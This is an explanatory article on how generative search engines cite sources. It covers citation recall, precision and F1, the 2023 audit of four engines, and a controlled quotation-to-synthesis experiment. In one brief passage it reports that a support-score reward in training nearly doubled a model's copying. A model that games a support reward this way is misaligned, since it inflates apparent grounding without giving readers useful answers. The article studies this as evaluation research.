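# The Trade-off Between Citation Verifiability and Answer Usefulness in Generative Search

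## How cited answers are produced and scored

Generative search systems such as Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini answer questions in prose and cite web pages for individual sentences so that readers can check the answer. A conventional search engine instead returns a list of links for the user to read. Several studies have found that the answers best supported by their citations tend to stay close to their sources' wording, and that readers rate such answers less useful than ones that condense and combine sources.

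*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives several answers to the question of whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. One answer consists of four quotations, each with its own citation: *Martín Fierro* is a 1974 Argentine film by Enrique Dawi; Dawi was an Argentine director and screenwriter; *Joy Division* is a 2006 British-German-Hungarian film by Reg Traviss; Traviss is a British director and writer. A reader can check each quotation by finding the same words in the source, but the answer doesn't include a yes or no. Another answer is a single sentence: no, the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed one film and the British filmmaker Reg Traviss the other. This resolves the question but takes longer to check, because none of the four quotations mentions both men and the reader has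 to combine them again.

An answer is extractive when it reuses its sources' own words, and abstractive when it rewords, shortens, supplements or draws conclusions from them. Synthesis is the kind of abstraction in the one-sentence film answer: it combines information from several sources into a statement that none of them makes alone. (The two film answers belong to a range of five kinds that Worledge and colleagues gave to human raters.)

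### From question to cited answer

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A retrieval component, which can be an ordinary search engine, fetches documents likely to contain parts of the answer. The system then gives a language model the question and the retrieved text in one prompt, with an instruction to write a self-contained answer from the sources. Each citation in the answer links a statement to its source.

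The amount of text behind a citation varies. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) split their document collections into 100-word passages. In their basic setup, they gave the model the best five, about as many as its prompt could hold. Short passages are also easier for people to check. Commercial engines at the time cited entire web pages.

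Some systems reverse the order: they write first and look for sources afterwards. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that drew on outside sources, 58% retrieved them before writing and 18% afterwards. (In most of the rest, the user supplied the evidence.)

Whether a system retrieves passages before or after writing an answer can greatly affect how well its citations support the answer. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions without any passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages, scoring 38.3 against 40.4 on a match with known short answers. But the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, against 73.6% when the model wrote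 from retrieved passages. Reading the outputs, the researchers found many correct sentences that resembled nothing in the collection of passages.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) favored adding citations after the text is written. Their human judges found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs cited this way, against 69% of those with citations written along with the text. In one of their datasets, though, the post-hoc method was given a fixed claim and only had to find a source for it, which is much easier than finding a source for whatever a model has written from memory. Retrieval brought the largest gains with both methods. Having a source close to the sentence seems to matter most, and the simplest way to ensure this is to write the sentence from the source.

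Training models to answer with evidence began with WebGPT (Nakano et al., 2021) and GopherCite (Menick et al., 2022). Both used reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer.

### Recall, precision and F1

Every citation score depends on a judgment about whether a source supports a sentence. The usual test, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence if it began with "According to this source". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album came out" passes, although the passage never gives his age. The test allows several sources at once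 and some reasoning across them, and it doesn't require the sentence to use the source's wording.

Combined sentences do give judges more to check and more to disagree about. Rashkin and colleagues add up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To approve that figure, a judge must do the sum, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. The one-sentence film answer is also open to dispute, because it cites three of the four quotations and omits the one that gives Dawi's nationality. The cited quotations show only that he directed an Argentine film, so a strict judge could fail the sentence for making an unsupported claim, a risk that a string of quotations avoids.

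Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned the test into two measures for an audit of four commercial engines, in which the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences. They treat each sentence as one statement. Nearly every statement about the world needs a source, in their view, even "The Pope is Catholic"; the exceptions are remarks by the system about itself and questions to the user. Citation recall is then:

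recall = (statements that their cited pages, taken together, fully support) ÷ (statements that need a source)

Citation precision looks at the citations one by one:

precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer. F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

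Both measures are necessary. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Citation F1, the harmonic mean, combines the two and stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose someone asks how to store potatoes and gets an answer of four sentences with four citations. The answer and its pages are invented.

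| Sentence | What the cited pages support | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes keep longest in a cool, dark place. | Page A: the whole sentence | Yes |
| Light turns them green, and warmth makes them sprout. | Page B: the greening. Page C: the sprouting | Yes, together |
| Onions stored beside them make them spoil sooner, and apples slow the sprouting. | Page D: the onions only | No |
| A paper bag is better than a plastic one. | No citation | No |

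Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Pages A, B and C count toward precision, B and C because together they fully support their sentence. Page D does not count, because nothing supports the half of its sentence about apples. Precision is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 60%.

### When two sources share one sentence

Liu and colleagues argue that a system should not lose points for combining information from several sources, so their precision measure allows for partial support. Their example is a sentence that lists two health benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with a citation after each. One cited page covers only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol, so each supports half of the sentence and together they support all of it. Both citations count, and precision is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%.

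If every citation must instead support the whole sentence, precision falls to zero, because neither page does so alone. Recall stays at 100% because it considers the pages together. A writer could restore precision by splitting the sentence in two and citing one page for each half. In the cycling answer, this would make almost no difference to the reader. But the "no" in the film answer depends on both directors' nationalities, so a page about only one director cannot support it. Under the strict rule, the safe course is to list the facts and omit the conclusion. Whether a score penalizes synthesis therefore depends on a detail of its definition that few leaderboard readers will look up.

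Researchers have drawn that line in different places. Worledge and colleagues count a citation if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, and *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) does the same. At the other end is ARGUE, an earlier evaluation method: according to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), it requires each cited document to support the full sentence. For the potato answer the three rules give these results, with recall at 50% throughout:

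| Rule for counting a citation | Pages that count | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supports at least one claim | A, B, C, D | 100% | 67% |
| Partial support counts if the citations jointly cover the sentence | A, B, C | 75% | 60% |
| It must support the whole sentence | A | 25% | 33% |

Page D illustrates the problem with the loosest rule. *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a similar real case, a sentence that contrasts a network hub with a switch but has a single citation, which supports only the half about the hub. The reader cannot confirm the half about the switch, yet a citation at the end of the sentence may lead people to trust all of it. In the cycling sentence, by contrast, the reader can confirm the missing half by clicking a link. A good rule has to separate these two cases. The rule of Liu and colleagues does, but it requires a judge who can recognize partial support.

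Gao and colleagues built ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. Their support checker, a model that estimates whether a text supports a statement, could answer only yes or no, so they used a removal test. If the cited passages together support a sentence, a citation fails only when it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations do. Neither the heart page nor the cholesterol page supports the cycling sentence alone, but together they do, so both citations count.

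But if the statement also cites a second page on heart health, either heart page can be removed and the remaining citations still support it. Both heart pages therefore fail, and precision drops to one in three, whereas human judges following Liu and colleagues would count all three citations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Their automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

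Later evaluations use large language models as judges, but this does not settle how to score a sentence that combines information from several pages. Venkit and colleagues have a model decide whether each source supports each statement, so the model checks the pages behind a combined sentence one at a time. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) also checks each page separately, but it first has a model break the report into discrete statements, which may split a sentence like the cycling one as needed.

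Recall has a similar problem. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the judge model rates support against all the cited text together, which favors synthesis. But its instructions reserve the top rating for statements "almost identical" to part of the source, so a judge that took them literally would mark down even faithful paraphrases.

None of these rules penalizes copying. When Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, it scored 99.4 on both recall and precision, but fluency fell from 66.6 to 20.8 and correctness from 40.4 to 35.1. Other measures can make up for this gap in an evaluation, but the gap matters more when a model is trained to maximize the support score. In the training runs of *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), one such reward nearly doubled the share of copied text.

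### Support, truth and usefulness

Verifiability is how fully and how easily a reader can confirm an answer from its cited sources. It does not measure whether the answer is true. If page A were wrong about cool, dark places, the first potato sentence would still pass. The sentence about paper bags fails because it has no citation, though it may be good advice. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging truth and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish verifiability from factuality and say that verifiability lets readers check the source and decide for themselves whether to trust it.

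Liu and colleagues measured usefulness as perceived utility. They showed people the question and the answer without its citations, and asked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". Worledge and colleagues used a three-point scale and warn that their raters may not have known enough to catch errors. A confident, well-written mistake can therefore rate highly. When Gao and colleagues collected ratings for three systems on the ambiguous factual questions, the averages were all between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5, although the systems differed in how often they were right.

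## The 2023 audit of four generative search engines

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat and found that verifiability conflicted with usefulness. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, and YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. The researchers suggested that copying explained both results, because copied sentences match their sources but may not answer the question. The scores fit this explanation, but four engines are too few to establish it, and in the same data the relation reverses when one compares question types instead of engines.

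### Questions and raters

Between late February and late March 2023, the researchers sent the same 1,450 queries to each engine and saved its first answer. The queries came from 12 sets, five of which had 150 queries each. Of these five, one held essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?", and another held debate questions written by a language model. Two came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of these used old posts, and the other used new posts, which the researchers sent to the engines as soon as they appeared, before a search engine could index the thread. The fifth set held how-to keywords, such as "cut avocado".

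The other seven sets had 100 queries each and came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. Some of these searches have a short answer, such as a name or a number ("how many episodes are there in quantum leap"). Others have only a longer answer (a paragraph, list or table), and the searches in one set have no answer in the collection.

The 34 raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had to pass a qualification test first. They rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility on five-point scales, removed the sentences that needed no source, and then checked the remaining sentences against their cited pages. Rating an answer with citations took about four minutes and paid a dollar.

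One person rated each answer. To measure agreement between raters, the researchers had three people rate each of 250 answers. Two raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, 82.2% on whether all the sentence's citations together supported it, and 86.4% on perceived utility. The researchers calculated the utility figure after merging the five-point scale into three categories (disagree, neutral and agree). All four engines averaged between 4 ("agree") and 5 ("strongly agree"), and the merger removes the difference between those two ratings. The 86.4% therefore gives little indication of whether raters would agree that one engine's answers were more useful than another's.

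### How the engines scored

The table gives the averages over all queries. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a sentence shares with the passage that supports it.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Perceived utility | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
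| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 | 31.3 |

YouChat's citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine, yet raters found its answers the most fluent and useful of the four engines. The raters judged these qualities without seeing the citations, so missing sources could not lower the scores.

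The other three engines had almost the same F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally: 70.9 for Bing Chat, 70.6 for perplexity.ai and 69.8 for NeevaAI. Perplexity.ai was therefore about as verifiable as Bing Chat, and its utility rating was 0.22 points higher. Among these three engines, the trade-off appears only when verifiability is measured by precision alone.

Many of the faulty citations supported part of the sentence they were attached to. Liu and colleagues released 11,037 judgments of individual citations from the audit. The cited page supported the whole sentence in 73% of them, part of it in 17%, and none of it in 10%.

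The engine scores are out of date because they describe early versions of these products. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a newer audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable cited statements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) put the unsupported share at only 11% for searches on trending topics.

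### The case for copying

Across the four engines, precision and perceived utility have a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would mean that the four points lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at how closely the engines followed their sources. Whenever a cited page supported at least part of a sentence, raters copied the fewest sentences from it needed to justify their verdict. The researchers compared the engine's sentence with this evidence using BLEU and BERTScore, which also gives credit for similar meaning in different words. Bing Chat stood out on both measures. Across the engines, each measure had a correlation of 0.80 with precision.

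Their hypothesis connects the two correlations. An engine that copies more gets higher precision because a page nearly always supports its own sentences, but its usefulness ratings fall when the copied sentences have little to do with the question or the rest of the answer. An engine that departs from its sources can more easily write something relevant, but it loses precision.

The audit's example is an All Souls question: "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" A conventional search for it mostly finds pages about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied from two of them. It answered that some researchers believe cooperation drives evolution, while others believe mutation and competition do. The cited pages fully support both statements, but mutation is irrelevant to a question about society. YouChat gave no citations, but its answer was about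 society. It described how cooperation makes systems more efficient and how competition encourages innovation, and concluded that both shape society.

The example shows how an answer can have perfect citations and be of little use. It is weaker evidence about copying, because the retrieved pages were about the wrong subject. Bing Chat could have paraphrased them freely, or combined them into one elegant sentence, and the answer would still have been about biology. YouChat's answer had no sources behind it to copy or to combine. To isolate the effect of copying, one would have to give both engines the same relevant pages and have one quote them and the other synthesize them. (A later experiment by Worledge and colleagues comes closer to this.)

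Other signs also suggest that the engines copied a lot. When the researchers used the titles of WikiHow articles as queries, the answers mostly repeated or paraphrased WikiHow, so the how-to set uses keywords instead. Copying often worked well. The engines gave balanced answers to popular debate questions by copying lists of pros and cons from web pages. The researchers presented the correlation as an observation about the engines of the time, and did not think that engines had to choose between reliable citations and useful answers.

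### What four points can show

A correlation of −0.96 sounds conclusive, but here it rests on four pairs of numbers. The averages in the table give r = −0.955. With exactly four points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation works out to one minus its size:

p = 1 − |r| = 1 − 0.955 ≈ 0.045

If precision and utility were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up in about one in 22 sets of four engines, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. But the audit's two citation scores and two quality ratings make four possible pairings, and only this one falls below the threshold.

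The usual 95% interval comes from a transformation of r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) ≈ −1.89

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of points. With four points it equals 1, so z ranges from about −3.85 to 0.07. Converted back, the correlation lies anywhere between −0.999 and 0.07. (This method is an approximation, so it can include zero even though the p-value is slightly below 0.05.)

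The next table also shows what happens when one engine is left out. Liu and colleagues report the first two correlations in their published paper, and everything else in the table is calculated from their averages.

| Pair of measures | All four engines | 95% interval | Without Bing Chat | Without YouChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and utility | −0.96 | −0.999 to 0.07 | −0.78 | −0.92 |
| BLEU and precision | 0.80 | −0.69 to 0.996 | −0.41 | 0.92 |
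| BLEU and utility | −0.86 | −0.997 to 0.57 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Recall and utility | −0.53 | −0.99 to 0.88 | −0.81 | 0.96 |

Leaving out one engine leaves correlations of only three points, which mean very little by themselves but show how much the results depend on that engine. The correlation between precision and utility keeps its sign whichever engine is left out. The correlation between overlap and precision, which the copying hypothesis relies on, changes sign without Bing Chat, which copied most and had the best precision. Among the other three engines, perplexity.ai copied least and had the highest precision. The relation between recall and utility also reverses without YouChat, so that the engines with higher recall are the more useful ones.

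The overlap figures are also limited to sentences with at least partial support from a cited page, since raters had no evidence to paste in for the others. Those sentences make up a large part of Bing Chat's output but a small and probably unrepresentative part of YouChat's, so YouChat's BLEU of 28.6 does not measure how much of its text was copied. Precision similarly excludes answers without citations, such as YouChat's on cooperation and competition, because there are no citations to divide by, but these answers still count toward the utility average.

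Average perceived utility ranged only from 4.34 for Bing Chat to 4.62 for YouChat, but this 0.28-point gap is probably real for these queries and raters. Each average covers more than a thousand answers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, an average of 1,450 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.03. The reason for the gap is still unclear, and more ratings of the same four engines would not explain it.

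The engines differed in more than how much they copied. They used different models and found pages in different ways. NeevaAI showed its answers inside a page of ordinary search results and declined to answer 22.7% of the queries. The other three were built for conversation and declined fewer than 0.5%. Liu and colleagues saw no sign that skipping hard questions improved an engine's scores on the rest, though it might be expected to. Tone, length and choice of pages could all affect how useful an answer seems. Any of them could produce the pattern if it happened to vary along with precision, and four engines are too few to separate their effects statistically.

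### Easy and hard questions

If better citations came at the cost of usefulness everywhere, the kinds of question with the highest precision should have the lowest utility ratings. In the audit it is the other way round:

| Kind of query | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions with a short answer | 63.4% | 77.4% | 4.62 |
| NaturalQuestions with only a longer answer | 53.6% | 74.8% | 4.55 |
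| NaturalQuestions without an answer | 53.4% | 73.5% | 4.52 |
| Essay, debate, forum and how-to queries | 47.8% | 72.3% | 4.43 |

All three scores fall from the top row to the bottom. Across the 12 sets, average precision and average utility correlate at 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.92. The correlation is also positive within each engine, at 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.68 for YouChat and 0.77 for perplexity.ai, though the first two are too weak to distinguish from zero with 12 points.

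The likely reason is that some questions are easier than others. Answers are better supported and more useful when a page states the information outright, because the engine can repeat it. One query in the audit was about how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child. No single table cell on Wikipedia contains that number, so an engine has to combine figures from several places. According to Liu and colleagues, the engines tended to string together loosely related facts instead, such as her total number of awards and the group's first one. Queries of this kind, where the answer is in a table but not in any one cell, had the lowest fluency of all 12 sets and below-average recall and precision.

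This reversal is consistent with the copying hypothesis, which predicts a loss of usefulness only when the copied text fails to answer the question. Comparing the four engines within each set of queries gives a sharper test. On eight of the nine sets without a short answer, the correlation between precision and utility is between −0.71 and −1.00; on the ninth, which contains the Beyoncé query, it is −0.10. On the three sets with a short answer, the correlations are −0.56, −0.34 and 0.00. The conflict is therefore generally weaker on the sets where copying should do the least harm, as the hypothesis predicts.

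Bing Chat's own scores are consistent with this. Its citation precision stays between 86.8% and 92.9% across the query sets, while its utility rating ranges from 4.09 on the new forum posts to 4.63 on lists with a short answer. Its citations were about as precise where its answers were less useful, as one would expect from an engine that copies whatever it finds.

I would not count these as 12 separate confirmations, though, because the same four engines appear in every set. If raters disliked Bing Chat's tone on open questions, for example, that dislike would affect every open-ended set and look like an effect of copying.

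### Two answers to one question

A comparison of engines and a comparison of question types give opposite signs, and neither is quite the comparison that matters. For someone designing an engine, or a reward for training one, the issue is what happens to the usefulness of an answer when its citations improve and the question stays the same. Averages over engines cannot show that. Take two invented engines, each with some answers that are more precise than others:

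| Engine | Less precise answers | More precise answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% precision, 4.2 utility | 100% precision, 4.4 utility | 90% precision, 4.3 utility |
| Y | 50% precision, 4.5 utility | 80% precision, 4.7 utility | 65% precision, 4.6 utility |

Within each engine, the more precise answers are also the more useful ones. A trade-off appears only in the averages, where X has better citations and Y has more useful answers. Readers might prefer Y's style, in which case Y could keep its readers while improving its citations, and X could adopt that style without losing precision. The averages in the last column would be the same even if the more precise answers were less useful within each engine.

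The positive correlation across question types has the same limitation. It shows that some questions allow answers that are both useful and well supported. The better-cited of two answers to the same essay question could still be the less useful one.

The annotations that Liu and colleagues released allow a closer analysis. For every answer, they include the query, the engine's name, the utility rating and the verdict on each citation. Most queries have answers from all four engines, so one could compare answers to the same question and check whether the better-supported ones got lower ratings. The analysis would also have to adjust for each engine's usual level on both scores, because otherwise Bing Chat's low ratings and high precision would reproduce the original correlation.

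No such reanalysis appears to have been published. *AttributionBench* (2024) reuses the audit's data to test how well automatic support checkers work, not to relate support to usefulness. A reanalysis would usually have only one utility rating per answer, most likely a 4 or a 5, and each answer's precision may rest on only a few citations. The resulting random variation tends to pull a correlation toward zero, so a weak result would be hard to interpret. Even a clear negative correlation would not show that copying was the cause, because nobody assigned the engines to copy or to paraphrase.

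The newer audit of AI Overviews comes closest to testing the trade-off on single answers. Agnoli and colleagues scored each answer against criteria that physicians had written for that question, then compared the scores with the share of cited statements that the sources supported. The rank correlation was 0.01, or essentially zero. Answers without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% for the rest. Because all the answers came from one engine, differences between products cannot explain the result. But the questions differed, and the automatic support checker agreed with human judges on only 81% of statements, so the audit could have missed a modest relation. The scores also measured medical accuracy and completeness, and readers may find an answer helpful even if it lacks both.

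## A controlled comparison, from quotation to free synthesis

In the 2023 audit, the engine that copied most from its sources also differed from the others in its model, search results and tone. Worledge and colleagues removed most of these differences by having one model, GPT-4, answer each question in quotations and then rewrite that answer with increasing freedom, so that all the versions rested on the same evidence. Raters found the freer versions more useful, but more of their sentences lacked full support, and each sentence took longer to check.

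The accuracy of individual citations hardly fell, though. It was much lower only in two other systems, which found some or all of their citations after writing. The way engines find their citations may therefore explain part of the −0.96 correlation between precision and usefulness that Liu and colleagues observed.

### Five kinds of answer

The five kinds differ in the logical relation between a sentence of the answer, S, and the quotations cited for it, Q. Q ⇒ S means that anyone who accepts the quotations must accept the sentence. Q ⇔ S means that the reverse also holds, so the sentence and the quotations contain the same information.

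| Kind | Relation | What the writer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | S is itself a quotation | List passages from the sources |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ S, with every quotation word for word inside S | Join quotations with a few words of its own |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ S | Reword, without dropping or adding information |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ S | Also omit details and draw conclusions |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in S | Also add claims that have no citation |

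The question about the two film directors shows the three middle kinds. The four quotations about the films and their directors are the quoted answer, and the single sentence beginning with "No" is the entailed one. The entailment goes only one way, because the quotations establish that the directors come from different countries, but a reader couldn't work out the year of either film from that sentence.

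Like the quoted answer, the paraphrased one has four sentences and no yes or no. It should also contain exactly the same information, but it doesn't quite. In the quotations, Dawi is an Argentine director and Traviss is a British one. In GPT-4's paraphrase, Dawi contributed to "Argentine cinema" and Traviss worked in "the British film industry". Read strictly, the paraphrase no longer gives either man's nationality, which is the only thing the question is about. The definitions describe what the researchers wanted from each version, which GPT-4 did not always produce.

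To illustrate the abstractive kind, they use a search for the actress who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*. The quoted answer refers to her only as "she", who had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy and won an Emmy for it. The abstractive answer gives her name, Elaine Stritch, which GPT-4 could supply because this version allowed it to add what it knew.

### Several answers from one set of quotations

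For each question, the researchers started from source snippets of about 1,000 characters. Two of their four question sets came with snippets that contained the answer. For the other two, they took the top 50 Google results, cut the pages into snippets and kept the ten most relevant.

The researchers then had GPT-4 answer each question in word-for-word quotations from the snippets. It made ten attempts per question, and they kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. In these quoted answers, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks, and the average quotation was 14.5 words long. The extractive answer was a list of the snippets the quotations came from.

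GPT-4 produced the other three kinds of answer by revising the quoted answer without seeing the snippets again. It received one prompt for a rewrite, another for a more concise version and a third for a version with additional information. In a separate step, it picked the quotations that supported each new sentence. So even here the model added citations after writing the sentences, but it had written them from a handful of quotations and could cite only those.

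This keeps the evidence constant, but it also carries the quoted answer's faults into the later versions. If the quoted answer missed the important passage, the paraphrased and entailed versions lack it too. A writer working directly from the snippets might choose different facts and organize them better, so the experiment may understate how good a synthesized answer can be.

The researchers added two systems for comparison. In the first, GPT-4 answered from memory, in about as many words as the entailed answers, and Google's Vertex service then looked for snippets to support each sentence. The second was Google Gemini with its "Double-check response" feature, which links sentences to web pages that support or contradict them, though the researchers counted only the supporting links. According to Google, the cited pages are not necessarily the ones Gemini used to write its answer.

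### What the raters judged

The 480 questions came in four sets. One contained real Google searches from NaturalQuestions, and another contained similar searches that began with the words "Explain to a third-grader". The multi-step set, which includes the film question, required facts from several sources. The medical set contained consumers' health questions.

Thirty-one raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each answer without its citations and rated its fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. For usefulness, a 3 meant the answer was concise and seemed satisfying, and a 1 meant it had too many irrelevant details or did not address the question.

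The raters then checked the citations sentence by sentence for recall (which the researchers call coverage) and precision. Precision follows the lenient rule, under which a citation needs to support only one claim, so the percentages are not comparable with those from the audit. No rater checked the citations in more than one version of the answer to the same question, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

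The researchers had also rated 80 questions in a pilot and found the same overall pattern. They had designed the five kinds, so they were hardly neutral judges, but the later raters had no such stake.

### The 200% gain in usefulness

Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% between the extractive lists and the answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory. They do not explain the calculation where they give this figure, and it cannot be a rise in the average rating. On a scale from 1 to 3, the largest possible rise is from all ones to all threes:

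(3 − 1) ÷ 1 = 200%

Other calculations could give a larger number. If the researchers subtracted one from every rating, the scale would run from 0 to 2, and a hypothetical rise from 1.6 to 2.8 on the original scale (75%) would become a rise from 0.6 to 1.8 (200%). Or they may have compared the share of answers with the top rating, which would triple if it went from, say, 30% to 90%. None of these calculations would show that the freer answers were three times as useful, because the three-point scale only ranks answers.

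Most of the gain also seems to come from the first step, from a list of snippets to a written answer. In a sample of 554 quoted answers, 410 (74%) got the top usefulness rating of 3. The average for quoted answers must then lie between 2.48 (if all the others got a 1) and 2.74 (if they all got a 2). Even perfect ratings would improve on that by at most 21%.

The extractive lists were easy to beat on usefulness because they averaged 236 words, against 57 for the quoted answers and 33 for the entailed ones, and the usefulness scale explicitly penalized irrelevant details. The 200% figure therefore mainly reflects how much people dislike reading raw search snippets. The difference between quotation and synthesis was much smaller, but it matters more for the trade-off.

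### Why quoted answers fell short

The researchers sorted the quoted answers that missed the top rating by what was wrong with them. An answer could have more than one fault:

| Question set | Below the top rating | Too long | Facts without the conclusion | Unsuitable style | Answer missed in the sources | Answer not in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 40 of 131 | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 25% | 27.5% |
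| For a third-grader | 39 of 141 | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step | 40 of 153 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Medical | 25 of 129 | 80% | 8% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

The problems with the quoted answers depended on the question. Someone with diabetes asked how often to check their blood sugar and got nine quotations, one of which explained that a device pricks your finger with a small needle. The entailed version fit the useful parts into four sentences. Another question asked for an explanation of the Episcopal Church's hierarchy for a third-grader, but the quotations included the words "bicameral" and "synodical". The entailed version said that the church is "like a big team that makes decisions together".

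In the multi-step set, 21 answers, just over half of those rated low, gave the facts without the conclusion, as in the film example. They make up about one in seven of all the multi-step answers in the sample. The researchers' method of choosing quoted answers probably raised this number, because it favored attempts with fewer words outside quotation marks. An attempt that ended with a conclusion in GPT-4's own words was therefore less likely to be chosen than one that stopped at the facts.

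Rewriting solved most of these problems. When a quoted answer missed the top rating for usefulness, the paraphrased version of the same answer reached it in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%. This comparison holds the question constant, unlike the averages in the audit. The percentages somewhat overstate the benefit of rewriting, because some of the low ratings were probably too harsh and would have been higher the second time even without a rewrite. Correcting for this would also require knowing how often a top-rated quoted answer lost its top rating after a rewrite.

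On the multi-step and medical questions, paraphrased answers, in which GPT-4 only reworded the quotations, were about as useful as the quotations themselves. Entailed answers, in which it could also omit details and draw conclusions, were more useful. Rewording alone clearly helped only when the answer was for a third-grader, and usefulness rose again when the model could also simplify the content.

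This suggests revising the audit's copying hypothesis. A source's wording is a problem when it doesn't suit the reader, but more often the problem is that the answer includes everything in the quoted passages and nothing that follows from them. A paraphrase that shares none of its source's wording can have the same fault.

Drawing conclusions introduces its own errors. One entailed answer to the question of whether Vavan and Kukuyevka are in the same country was "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country". The "Yes" was wrong, even though the answer placed one in Iran and the other in Russia. Quotation also has risks. One quoted answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, but the words came from a multiple-choice exercise, where students had to judge that statement among others.

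### Evidence first or citations afterwards

Precision was between 95% and 100% in all five kinds of answer built from the chosen quotations. In the samples the researchers examined, raters rejected 1% of the citations in quoted answers, 4% in entailed answers, 21% in answers GPT-4 wrote from memory, and 17% in Gemini's answers.

Recall varied more. The next table is calculated from the researchers' counts of sentences and failures. The second percentage column excludes sentences without citations.

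| Kind of answer | Citation recall | Recall among cited sentences | Citations per cited sentence | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 97% | 1.19 | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 92% | 1.33 | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 88% | 1.90 | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 85% | 1.75 | 38 |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations afterwards | 43% | 70% | 3.14 | 34 |
| Gemini | 17% | 56% | 1.00 | 48 |

Raters found Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, but the entailed answers had about five times the recall. (Gemini's recall is 15.0% counting only the sentences that need a source, as the researchers do in their main results.) Gemini's sentences also took longer to check. So in 2024 it was possible, at least in a laboratory, to produce answers that were better supported than Gemini's and about as useful.

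The researchers report that recall fell by more than half across the whole range, mostly because of the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory. Recall fell from 90% to 85% between quoted and entailed answers, while usefulness clearly rose. The drop to 76% in the abstractive answers was unavoidable, because the researchers had asked for added information and the definition allows it to go uncited. The quoted, paraphrased and entailed answers would all have had full recall if GPT-4 had followed the definitions perfectly. Their lower recall was due to mistakes by the model or the raters, and a better model could recover much of the loss.

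Most of the two comparison systems' bad citations pointed to a page that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. For a sentence on the purpose of plain English, Vertex cited the house style of the International Organization for Standardization, which describes the organization's own documents in similar words. The entailed answers more often cited a page that was on the right subject but less specific than the sentence.

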